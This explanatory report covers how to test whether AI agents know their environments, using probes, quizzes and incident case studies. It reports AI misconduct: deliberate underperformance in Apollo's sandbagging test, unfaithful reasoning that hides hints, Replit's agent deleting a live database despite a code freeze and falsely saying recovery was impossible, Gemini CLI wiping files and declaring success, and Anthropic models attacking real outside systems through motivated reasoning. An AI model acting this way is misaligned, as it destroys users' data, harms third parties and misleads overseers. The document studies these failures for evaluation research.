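More training data greatly helped the models when play followed their predictions, but hardly helped against an opponent that looked for their mistakes. None of the 24 models was sound. In the last row, white used the probabilities the model gave to illegal replies, so a tester can run this attack only with access to those probabilities.

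These figures are for whole games, which makes the models look worse than a test of single moves would. If black makes 60 moves in a game and errors are independent, a model that makes an illegal move in 17.2 percent of games does so on about 0.3 percent of its moves. Under the same assumptions, the 97.2 percent rate under attack corresponds to about 6 percent of moves, so most of the model's moves could still be legal.

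The training data also affected how often models broke the rules. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 10.7 percent of its games against random play, compared with 67.3 percent for the model trained on 10 million random games. The first model may have done better because it played well enough to checkmate a random opponent quickly, which left fewer moves on which to err, rather than because human games are better for learning the rules. Balogh and Jelasity cite earlier findings, including those of Vafa and colleagues, that models learn the true rules better from random sequences than from skilled ones. This makes sense because a skilled player avoids both illegal moves and bad ones, so a model that sees only skilled play has little evidence to separate the two.

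Training methods that give the model more information about the rules did not always help. One method showed it all the legal moves in each position instead of only the move played. After training on 10 million random games, the model made an illegal move in 90.0 percent of the games that followed its own predictions, compared with 17.2 percent when trained only on the moves played. This is possibly because the method teaches the model to spread its probability evenly over dozens of moves, so slightly overestimating one illegal move is enough to make it the top choice, which the model then plays. If so, the test measures how the model picks its move as well as its knowledge of the rules.

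### How far the two cases conflict

The theorem of Richens and colleagues also implies that an agent without an accurate model must handle some goals within its range badly. The taxi models of Vafa and colleagues fit this prediction, because they had a wrong map and failed when they had to reach destinations after detours. Their success on familiar routes is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover agents that are good only at such routes.

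The experiments also differ from the theorem in what they study. The chess and orbit models continue sequences and don't pursue goals that a tester sets. The taxi models have destinations, but all their goals are of one kind, and they can't observe their position. In the theorem, an agent has to choose well between alternatives such as "pass through this intersection and then find the northbound street blocked" and "pass through it and find the street open". The taxi models had no goals like these, and a model with imaginary streets in its map would probably choose badly between such alternatives.

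Researchers still disagree about how much to infer from success on ordinary tasks. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks moves agents towards developing a world model, which then helps them with tasks they have never seen. The taxi and chess results show that a network can become very good at its usual work long before it has such a model. Both could be true of the same agent at different stages of training, or in different parts of its environment. Task success and quiz scores also diverged in the quizzes on text games, but the scoring makes it hard to tell whether this was the same effect.

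### What to measure on current agents

*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem in arguing that LLM agents need world models. It also reports that agents doing search, terminal and programming work repeatedly accept unsupported assumptions as facts and keep to plans that new evidence has contradicted. Whether the theorem applies to these agents depends on their failure rates over a broad range of goals, which ordinary benchmarks don't report.

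To measure those rates, a tester would draw goals at random from everything possible in an environment, including pointless ones such as locking the note in the chest, and compare the agent's success rate with the best possible rate at each depth. In a game without randomness, the best possible rate is 100 percent for any reachable goal, so the comparison is easy. The tasks in T2QBench are unsuitable for this measurement because there are only about seven per environment and most have short solutions. A tester should report both the average and the worst results. A single goal that the agent always fails raises its worst-case failure rate to 1 and makes the original guarantee empty, but Nayebi's version for averages may still apply.

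The extraction procedure could also be run on an LLM agent in an environment whose code gives the true transition probabilities. A binary search for the switching point would need about seven questions for 100 attempts, or more if the agent's choices vary from run to run. Testing every transition in an environment is unrealistic, since even the three-room game has 2,880 possible states if players can relock the chest and put only the apple in it. A tester would have to choose the most important transitions, such as those that a plan depends on, and test them one at a time as Lu and colleagues propose.

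An agent could fail these questions because the goals are contrived. "Walk west and then succeed at most seven times in ten, or walk east and then succeed more often" is hard to read, and choosing well requires some knowledge of probability. Stating the true probability in the prompt would control for this. If the agent still chose badly, its choices in the main test would be weak evidence of what it knows about the lock.

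Testers can also adapt the detour and the Myhill–Nerode tests. For the detour test, the harness could replace one of the agent's actions with another legal one, show the agent the real result, and record whether it still completes the task. To test compression, a tester would bring the agent to the same state by two different routes, set the same goal, and compare what it does next. To test distinction, the tester would choose two histories that end with the same observation but require different actions, such as the two versions of the note. Because LLM agents vary from run to run, the tester would have to repeat each history several times. A difference between the two routes counts as a compression error only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of one route.

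## Whether an agent's answers show what it believes and acts on

A quiz records what an agent says, while a detour or a changed task shows what it does. Either can differ from what the agent's activations encode. An agent may also explain a good choice incorrectly or give a false answer on purpose.

### Reading a fact from the activations

To find out whether a model encodes the state of the lock in the three-room game, researchers would run it on many games in which the chest is sometimes locked and sometimes not. At a chosen point in each game, they record one layer's activations as a list of numbers $h$, and look up in the game's code whether the chest is locked. A linear probe then computes

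$$P(\text{locked}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until these probabilities fit the recorded cases. The language model itself stays unchanged.

The next step is to test the probe on games different enough from the training games that it can't succeed by recognising them. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trains probes to read whether an action is valid and which facts hold after it, using a random 80 percent of the examples for training. If steps from the same plan end up in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising the plan. Using separate environments for training and testing avoids this.

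Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to two language models, BART and T5. They fine-tuned the models on records of TextWorld games and on Alchemy, a set of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. For TextWorld, they trained a linear probe to classify each fact about an object as true, false or undetermined. "Undetermined" covers facts that the player hasn't discovered, much like "non-answerable" in a quiz.

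The table shows the percentage of objects for which every fact was right, and the percentage of complete TextWorld states:

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, objects | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, complete states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
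| Most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The trained network's accuracy is easy to overrate without the baselines. In Alchemy it is 75.5 percent, but an untrained network reaches 64.9 percent, so the trained network closes only about 30 percent of the gap between the best baseline and a perfect score. For objects in TextWorld, it closes about 83 percent of the corresponding gap.

A successful probe still doesn't show that the model uses the fact, as *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) points out. Li and colleagues tested for use by editing the activations in Alchemy. They prepared two texts with the same starting beakers. In the first text, the first beaker is then emptied, and in the other, the second is. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the part for the second beaker with the matching part from the other text.

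No text had described both beakers as empty. Yet 75.4 percent of the instructions T5 produced after the edit made sense if both were empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unedited texts. The model was therefore using the edited activations to some extent. Li and colleagues note that the experiment does not show whether a model's mistakes come from errors in the state it encodes.

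A probe can also fail because researchers looked for a fact in the wrong form. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes did badly at reading whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that were small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, but such a probe might be computing part of the answer itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with linear probes by testing whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had encoded the board in these terms, which suited choosing the next move.

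### Probing an agent in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed a current kind of LLM agent, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through small grid mazes toward a goal. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose a move. The probes predicted what each square contained from the model's activations just before it began reasoning.

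Probes that were small neural networks identified about 70 percent of the squares. On 11-by-11 grids they identified 75.7 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for linear probes. Their maps were blurred, but the estimated positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which requires a simple function, this is weaker evidence of a world model than an accurate linear probe would be. The grid was also in the prompt, so the study doesn't test whether an agent keeps track of things it can no longer see. Arghal and colleagues avoided hiding parts of the maze because LLM agents, including leading ones, navigated partly hidden mazes poorly.

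The decoded maps can help explain an agent's mistakes. If a move is wrong in the real maze but would be right on the decoded map, the agent may have acted sensibly on a false belief. On average, 57.9 percent of the wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. Some of these must match by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid.

Over all moves, however, about 86.9 percent were optimal in the real maze and 82.5 percent on the decoded map, so the map can't be exactly what the agent acted on. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent plans with some uncertainty about positions, because its moves fit better when several likely locations for the agent and the goal are accepted. But accepting more locations makes more moves count as optimal, so the score would rise even if the agent didn't plan this way.

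The timing of the probe also affected the result. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy at reading the map fell from 75 to 60 percent, while another probe's accuracy at reading the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. The model may need the map less once it has decided where to go. A tester who probed only at the moment of action could wrongly conclude that the agent never had much of a map.

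Editing the activations did not confirm that the agent relied on the information the probes had decoded. Editing a single layer, at the text positions where the probes had worked, did not change the agent's moves. Its moves changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, either where the grid appeared in the prompt or just before the move. This may be because the network stores the same fact in several places. In TextWorld, Li and colleagues could decode an object's state almost as well from words naming a different object. An edit that leaves such copies intact may have no effect even if the model uses the fact.

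### What a model encodes and what it reports

Probes can also show whether a model has information that is missing from its quiz answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares probes of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with the models' own answers to direct questions, in games with hidden information such as an opponent's cards. The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons.

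The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they had learned from games with known answers and the models had to answer without such practice. To check that the probes weren't solving the problem themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple predictors on the visible record of the game. These predictors did almost as well as the probes at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which requires little more than counting. But they stayed near chance on facts that take more reasoning, such as which of two types of opponent the model was facing. For those facts, the models had worked out something that they didn't report accurately.

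Next, the researchers asked whether the models acted on the encoded information. In a repeated game with two actions, choosing the best action for the decoded belief would have raised the payoff in about 95 percent of games. That figure includes very small losses, since a model that puts even a little probability on the worse action loses something on average, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play closed only 34.4 percent of the gap between random and perfect play.

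Sobotka and colleagues call this a belief-action gap, but much of it may have little to do with beliefs about the opponent. They drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one action scores more whatever the opponent does. In the example prompt they print, action B scores 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A only 4.2 or 4.4, so a model that picks A has failed to compare the numbers it was given. The models also favoured the letter A regardless of what it stood for, and they could not reason in writing because the prompt told them to output only a letter. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

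A further experiment changed the encoded belief directly by replacing the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $w$ contains the probe's weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In the repeated game, this moved the models' choices closer to how they played against the kind of opponent the new belief described in about 70 percent of trials, where chance would give 50. For gpt-oss in a poker game, the figure was about 50 percent. The encoded beliefs therefore influenced the models' choices somewhat, but not reliably.

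### Stating the right action and taking another

An agent may not act on a correct answer even when it has just written it down. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the knowing-doing gap and describes models that write out a correct algorithm but don't execute it correctly.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with Google's Gemma 2 27B. The model faced a row of buttons that paid different average rewards and had 50 presses to earn as much as it could. Its instructions were to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the algorithm's value for each button, and press the button with the highest value. A standard version of UCB gives button $a$ the value

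$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is its average reward so far, $N_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. Suppose that after 20 presses, red has averaged 0.5 over 15 of them and blue 0.3 over 5. Red's value is about 1.13 and blue's about 1.39, so the algorithm picks blue to learn more about it. An untried button comes before both.

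Schmied and colleagues counted the model as knowing what to do if its calculations identified the right button, which they did in 87 percent of cases. The model also pressed that button in 21 percent of cases, and in 58 percent it made a "greedy" press, choosing the best of the buttons it had already tried. The last two figures seem to be shares of all presses. If so, the model followed its correct calculations only about a quarter of the time. The paper's introduction says that 64 percent of presses after correct reasoning were greedy, which roughly fits this reading.

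Once a player has tried every button, the greedy choice is the correct one, so the errors must come mostly from failing to press untried buttons. The result may therefore be weak evidence about knowledge unrelated to exploring. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the algorithm. They also report that reinforcement learning narrows the gap, but they fine-tuned the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, whereas they had measured the gap on the 27B version.

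Other researchers have questioned this kind of evidence. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) found that single choices are a poor basis for judging whether a model is too greedy, because the results depended heavily on which histories the researchers showed it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) objects that earlier studies can't measure how much an agent loses by failing to act on what it knows. Measuring that loss requires comparing the agent with a reference player that has exactly the same information. In the three-room game, for example, it would be unfair to compare an agent that hasn't found the note with a player who knows which key fits. *STOCKTAKE*'s score runs from 0 for a player that ignores the warning signs to 1 for one that draws the best possible conclusions from them.

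A harness can close part of the gap between what a model calculates and what it does by performing the last step itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests having an external program run the algorithm that the model has written. In the button game, that program would press the button with the highest value, so a correct calculation would always lead to the correct press.

### Defining a concept and applying it

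In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) question more generally whether good answers show knowledge. They first argue that a short exam can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake.

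Formally, let $f(x)$ be 1 if somebody accepts $x$ as a correct use of the concept and 0 otherwise, and let $f^*$ be the correct judgement. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if any person who answers all of $S$ correctly must have $f = f^*$. A model has "potemkin understanding" if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \qquad \text{but } f \neq f^*.$$

A model has "Potemkin understanding" when it passes an exam but makes mistakes elsewhere that no person who passed would make. The term comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to give an impression of prosperity.

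To test whether models can use the concepts they define, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then classify examples of each concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 27 percent of the examples and got 40 percent of the production tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks wrong. The paper reports the classification result as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, which is twice the error rate, so that guessing would score 1.

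The paper doubles the error rate, which makes its results easy to misread. In a second test, the models answered questions they had written themselves and then graded the answers. The grading was wrong in 31 percent of cases. The paper doubles this to 0.62 and presents it as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins.

A more basic objection is that a correct definition may not show understanding even in people, since many students can recite a definition and still fail to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring correct answers to several classification questions, but this improved the models' success on further questions only modestly. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they don't report testing people on the same tasks.

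The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with itself by asking it to judge examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases and o3-mini in 1.5 percent. This measure needs no assumption about people, but it can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. DeepSeek-R1, for example, contradicted itself in 2 percent of cases but misclassified about 23 percent of the examples.

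An environment quiz makes a similar assumption when it treats a correct statement of a rule as knowledge of the rule. An agent that answers "a locked chest needs its matching key" might still give "open chest" as its next command. A quiz can guard against this with differently worded questions about the rule, a prediction that depends on it and the command that would achieve a given result.

### Acting correctly and explaining it wrongly

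An agent can also be right about the environment and wrong about its own reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their method identifies features, which are patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning, and maps which of them influence the answer. They can then change a feature to check whether the answer changes as expected. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes another example, in which replacing the features for Texas with those for California made the model name Sacramento instead of Austin as the state capital.

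For the sum, the researchers found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to learn to do it in its own way. The company also says that its tracing method captures only part of the computation, so its account is incomplete too.

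Written reasoning has a similar problem, even though it comes before the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and the test is hard because a model can easily use a hint without mentioning it. Models may write more complete reasoning when they need it to solve a difficult problem.

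A tester should keep questions about the environment separate from questions about the agent's decisions. The tester can check the answer to "Which key fits the chest?" against the game's code, but not the answer to "Why did you take the brass key?" An agent may answer the first correctly and the second incorrectly. If the agent says it took the brass key because a note named it, the tester can replay the game with a note that names the iron key. If the agent still reaches for the brass key, it was probably relying on something else.

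### Answering falsely on purpose

All these tests become less reliable if an agent has a reason to do badly. Arghal and colleagues mention that a system with goals its developers didn't intend might fail a safety test because failing serves those goals. An agent could also hide what it knows about an environment if a high score would lead to tighter restrictions, or report that a job has succeeded because such reports earned rewards in training.

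In its 2024 paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Apollo Research tested whether models would deliberately underperform. Agents had to take an arithmetic test, and some found a document saying that developers would remove the arithmetic ability of any model that scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 percent. Apollo Research had built the situation to provoke underperformance, so the result shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but it is little evidence of how often models do so in ordinary tests.

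Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal calculations may reflect the theft, but the footage looks normal to the people watching. The goal is to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" based on what the system knows.

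The obvious method, training the reporter on cases where people know the answer, could produce either of two reporters that do equally well on those cases. One translates the system's own knowledge into words, while the other works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and nobody can supply the correct label in those cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu discuss many ways of favouring the first reporter and find a possible counterexample to each.

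A test environment built from code mostly avoids this problem, because the code gives the right label even when the screen is misleading. The problem returns when someone uses the agent in a real system such as ServiceNow, where hidden workflows can run while the screen shows a success message. A reporter trained on what users can see might repeat that message even if the agent had worked out what the workflows would do.

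Probes have had some success in artificial versions of the problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Even in those cases, a probe trained on truthful cases could often read the right answer from the models' activations. It recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful cases in how well true statements could be told apart from false ones, and 75 percent on questions harder than those in its training. These models had learned to be wrong in response to a single word, so it may be harder to detect a model that has learned to hide information in less obvious ways.

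Detecting deliberate underperformance has proved more difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide abilities, and another tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. A little training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

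### Comparing an answer with an action

The simplest check available to most testers is to compare what an agent says with what it does at the same moment. A question asked before the agent acts may remind it of something it would otherwise have overlooked, and one asked afterwards lets it answer from the result. With an LLM agent, the tester can avoid both problems by copying the context window and any external memory just before the decision, then questioning one copy and letting the other continue the task.

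The table applies this to an agent standing at the locked chest with both keys. The question is "Which key fits the chest?", and the action is the first key it tries:

| Answer | First key tried | What this supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass (right) | Brass (right) | The agent knows which key fits and uses that knowledge | Luck, since there are only two keys. Games with more keys and different pairings make this less likely |
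| Brass (right) | Iron (wrong) | The agent can state the fact, but its choice didn't follow from it | The question prompted it to look up the note, or it wanted to see what the iron key does |
| Iron (wrong) | Brass (right) | The agent's success is not evidence that it can state the rule | It guessed the key, misread the question, encoded the fact without reporting it, or answered falsely on purpose |
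| Iron (wrong) | Iron (wrong) | The agent holds a false belief and acts on it | It guessed both times, or underperformed on purpose. Repeated runs can rule out guessing but not intent |

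## What test results imply for trusting an agent's plan

Comparing an agent's answer with its action tests one belief at a time. Deciding whether to let an agent carry out a plan requires judging many beliefs together, because each step works only if certain facts hold when the agent reaches it.

### How a plan depends on facts

In the three-room game, an agent might plan to fetch the apple like this:

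| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Go east | The kitchen is east of the hall |
| Take the brass key | The key is in the kitchen |
| Go west twice | The hall and then the study lie in that direction |
| Unlock the chest | The chest is in the study, and the brass key fits it |
| Open the chest and take the apple | The apple is in the chest |

If the brass key is somewhere else, the agent can still walk to the study, but it can't unlock the chest, open it or take the apple. A false belief about the apple affects only the last step, but the agent doesn't discover the mistake until it has done everything else.

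Plans for real work usually depend on more facts than this. Suppose a plan needs 12 independent facts and the agent is right about each with probability 0.95. As with a series of predictions, these probabilities multiply, so it is right about all 12 with probability

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54.$$

An agent that scores 95 percent on a quiz could base nearly half of its plans on at least one false fact. If each plan relies on 12 facts and the errors are independent, about 54 percent of plans will rely on no false facts. If the errors are not independent, that share could be as high as 95 percent (when all the mistakes fall in the same plans) or as low as 40 percent (when no plan has more than one).

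Many of these plans would still succeed, because an agent that reads the result of each action can notice a mistake and plan again. It can't do so after an irreversible step, so the facts behind such steps deserve checking first, even when they are less likely to be false. Let $q$ be the probability that a belief is false, $L$ the loss from acting on it, and $c$ the cost of a check that always finds the error. The check is worth making if

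$$qL > c.$$

Suppose the agent is 70 percent sure that the brass key is in the kitchen, and searching elsewhere would take four extra commands. The expected loss is 1.2 commands. The agent is 95 percent sure that the brass key fits the chest, but in the version where a wrong key jams the lock, a mistake loses the game. If losing is as bad as wasting 100 commands, the expected loss is 5 commands. Reading the note takes one command, so the agent should do that before using the key, even though it is six times more likely to be wrong about the key's location.

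### Two data losses in July 2025

Gemini CLI is a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer. It reportedly destroyed the files of Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July 2025 and links to Gupta's report, on which the other accounts depend.

Gupta had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a news report in the same database, *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent's command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent moved the files one by one as if the subfolder existed. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. Each file received the same new name and overwrote the one before it, so only the last file remained.

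The agent wrongly believed the folder existed, and it also failed to allow for an unusual rule about moving files. If Windows had blocked the move to a missing folder, the false belief would have led only to an error message. A quiz that weights every fact equally would count the missing folder as one wrong answer among many.

The agent did make a check, but a check is informative only if its result depends on whether the belief being tested is true. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on repairing the damage that agents cause, describes how the agent listed the original folder after the moves, saw no files, and declared this part of the job finished. The original folder would have looked just as empty if the files had arrived safely. Listing the new folder before the first move would have revealed the problem.

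When Gupta asked for his files back, the agent looked for them in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this position should attempt repairs, since it is still acting on the false belief that caused the damage. He recommends setting up ways to recover that don't depend on the agent, such as read-only backups and logs written before each operation.

A few days earlier, a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

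The deletion is therefore poor evidence that the agent had a false belief about its environment. The agent had the relevant instructions and acted against them, and a better understanding of the database might not have stopped it. Its later explanation was that it had panicked after some queries returned no results, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation says a rollback also reverses database changes, so somebody could have checked the claim in minutes. Lemkin didn't know whether the agent had invented its wrong answer or was unaware of the option. If he had believed it, he might have lost the data permanently.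 Users should check an agent's claim that damage can't be undone as carefully as its claim that an action is safe.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes afterwards. One was the automatic separation of development databases from live ones, which protects live data whether an agent misunderstands the system or ignores its instructions. Another was a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

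### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

A year later, Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which several of its models misjudged what kind of environment they were in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models broke into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and described it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

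The models differed in how they responded to signs that the systems were real:

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did when signs emerged that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Targets belonging to the exercise | Hardly considered that they might belong to an outsider, and continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The intended target, which had the same name as a real company | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason |
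| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulation | Considered that the internet might be real, rejected the idea and continued |
| Internal research model | Simulated machines | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The false belief began with the prompt, so poor exploration can't explain it. But most of the models didn't change course when later evidence contradicted the prompt. The clearest example is Mythos 5, which was about to publish a harmful software package on a public registry and reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was staged, because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouch for secure connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The organisations and the date were both real. The model presumably expected an earlier date because of its training data, so an outdated belief made it treat real evidence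 as a sign of staging. When 15 real systems installed the package, it took the automated scanners among them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Opus 4.7 continued the attack after recognising that the company was real, so a false belief that everything was simulated can't explain its behaviour. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic doesn't report such reasoning for the other two, although it later says in the same post that the models continued because they assumed this. If Opus 4.7 also assumed this in those two runs, its mistake was thinking that it had permission to attack the company. Otherwise, it knowingly attacked an outsider in both.

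Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Accurate information about the network would have fixed only part of this. Motivated reasoning also makes it harder to distinguish a false belief from disregard for the rules, because a model trying to finish its task may accept weak evidence that it is allowed to. A tester could check for motivated reasoning by giving a model the same evidence with and without an unfinished task that depends on the answer.

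Of the three models in the July report, only the newest, an internal research model, stopped, and even it went further than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, since each model faced a different scenario. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to conduct an independent review.

### Asking a model whether its setting is a test

These incidents depended largely on a single fact, and researchers have quizzed models on a closely related one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked models to estimate the probability that each one came from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a measure called AUC, which means it would give a random test transcript a higher probability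 than a random real one 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

A good average on such a quiz can hide the errors that matter. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. As far as the review could tell, a program that always answered "my targets are simulated" would have been right in all but the six harmful runs, for an accuracy above 99.99 percent. As with the no-change baseline for predictions, a tester has to report accuracy on the rare cases separately.

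The cost of an error also determines how sure an agent needs to be before it acts. Let $p$ be the probability that a target belongs to an outsider, $H$ the harm if it does, and $G$ the benefit of continuing if it doesn't. Continuing is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)\,G > pH.$$

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, $p$ has to be below about 0.1 percent, so an agent that is 99 percent sure it is in an exercise should still stop and ask.

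SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Anthropic has since asked Opus 4.6 a more specific question, about the system it had attacked. The model answered 79 percent of the time that the system had been built for the exercise, and 21 percent of the time that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise. It never answered that the system probably belonged to an unrelated third party. During the run, the model had considered that possibility in only 1 percent of its reasoning passages.

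The 21 percent would have counted as correct on a quiz that asked only "Is this machine real or simulated?", even though the model was wrong about whether it had permission. The questions to ask before a harmful action are who owns the system and whether the owner has agreed to it.

The model's answers after the run agree with its reasoning during the run, which makes deliberate misreporting less likely. They don't rule out motivated reasoning, because the model may have been defending what it had already done. In the model's favour, it had tried to abandon the exercise eight times after accidentally making its assigned target unreachable, according to SC Media.

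### Checking assumptions against the system

An agent can list the facts that its plan depends on, and the harness can then check them. Each entry should state how the agent knows the fact and which read-only command would give a different result if it were false. For Gupta's files, a useful list would have looked like this:

| Assumption | Basis | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The new folder exists | The agent sent the command to create it | List the new folder |
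| Moving a file puts it inside that folder | General knowledge | Move a copy of one file and look for it there |
| The files can be recovered if something goes wrong | None | Look for a backup |

The second column separates what the agent has observed from what it has inferred. "I sent the command" is evidence about the agent's action, not about the folder. The harness should run the check itself and compare the result in code, because an agent that overlooked one failed command might misread another.

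The main weakness is that the agent has to think of the assumption. An agent that takes for granted that its command worked may never write that assumption down. A fixed list of checks for each type of action reduces this problem. For example, the harness could check that the destination exists and that a backup is available before any command that moves, overwrites or deletes something. Checks also take up steps that the agent could use for its task.

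Checks can also become outdated before the agent acts. If somebody deletes the folder between the check and the move, the files are at risk again. The harness should run the most important checks right before the steps that depend on them, or combine the check and the action in one command that fails safely.

### Asking permission and making dry runs

The harness can also pause before irreversible steps and ask a person. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's Claude Code can specify actions the agent may not take without permission. Some programmers prefer to let the agent make more decisions by itself, partly because it saves time. Asking only before irreversible steps limits interruptions.

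The person also needs the right information to approve a plan. If the agent had asked "May I move your files into the new folder?", Gupta would presumably have agreed, since he had asked for that. A better request would show the new folder's current contents and say whether a backup exists. The harness should collect this information directly from the system. If the agent writes the request from its own false beliefs, the person will approve the plan based on those same beliefs.

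In a dry run, a tool reports what a command would do without doing it, or the agent tries the command on a copy. This checks both the state and the rules, because the real software produces the result. Trying Gupta's file moves on a complete copy of the folder would have left a single file, no matter how sure the agent was about the destination.

The copy has to behave like the original. In *World of Workflows*, hidden workflows lowered a user's clearance after an equipment assignment. In a copy of the database without those workflows, the assignment would appear safe. Actions with effects outside the copy, such as emailing a customer, also have to be simulated, and a poor simulation can hide the effect that the user most needs to see.

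### Simulating actions first

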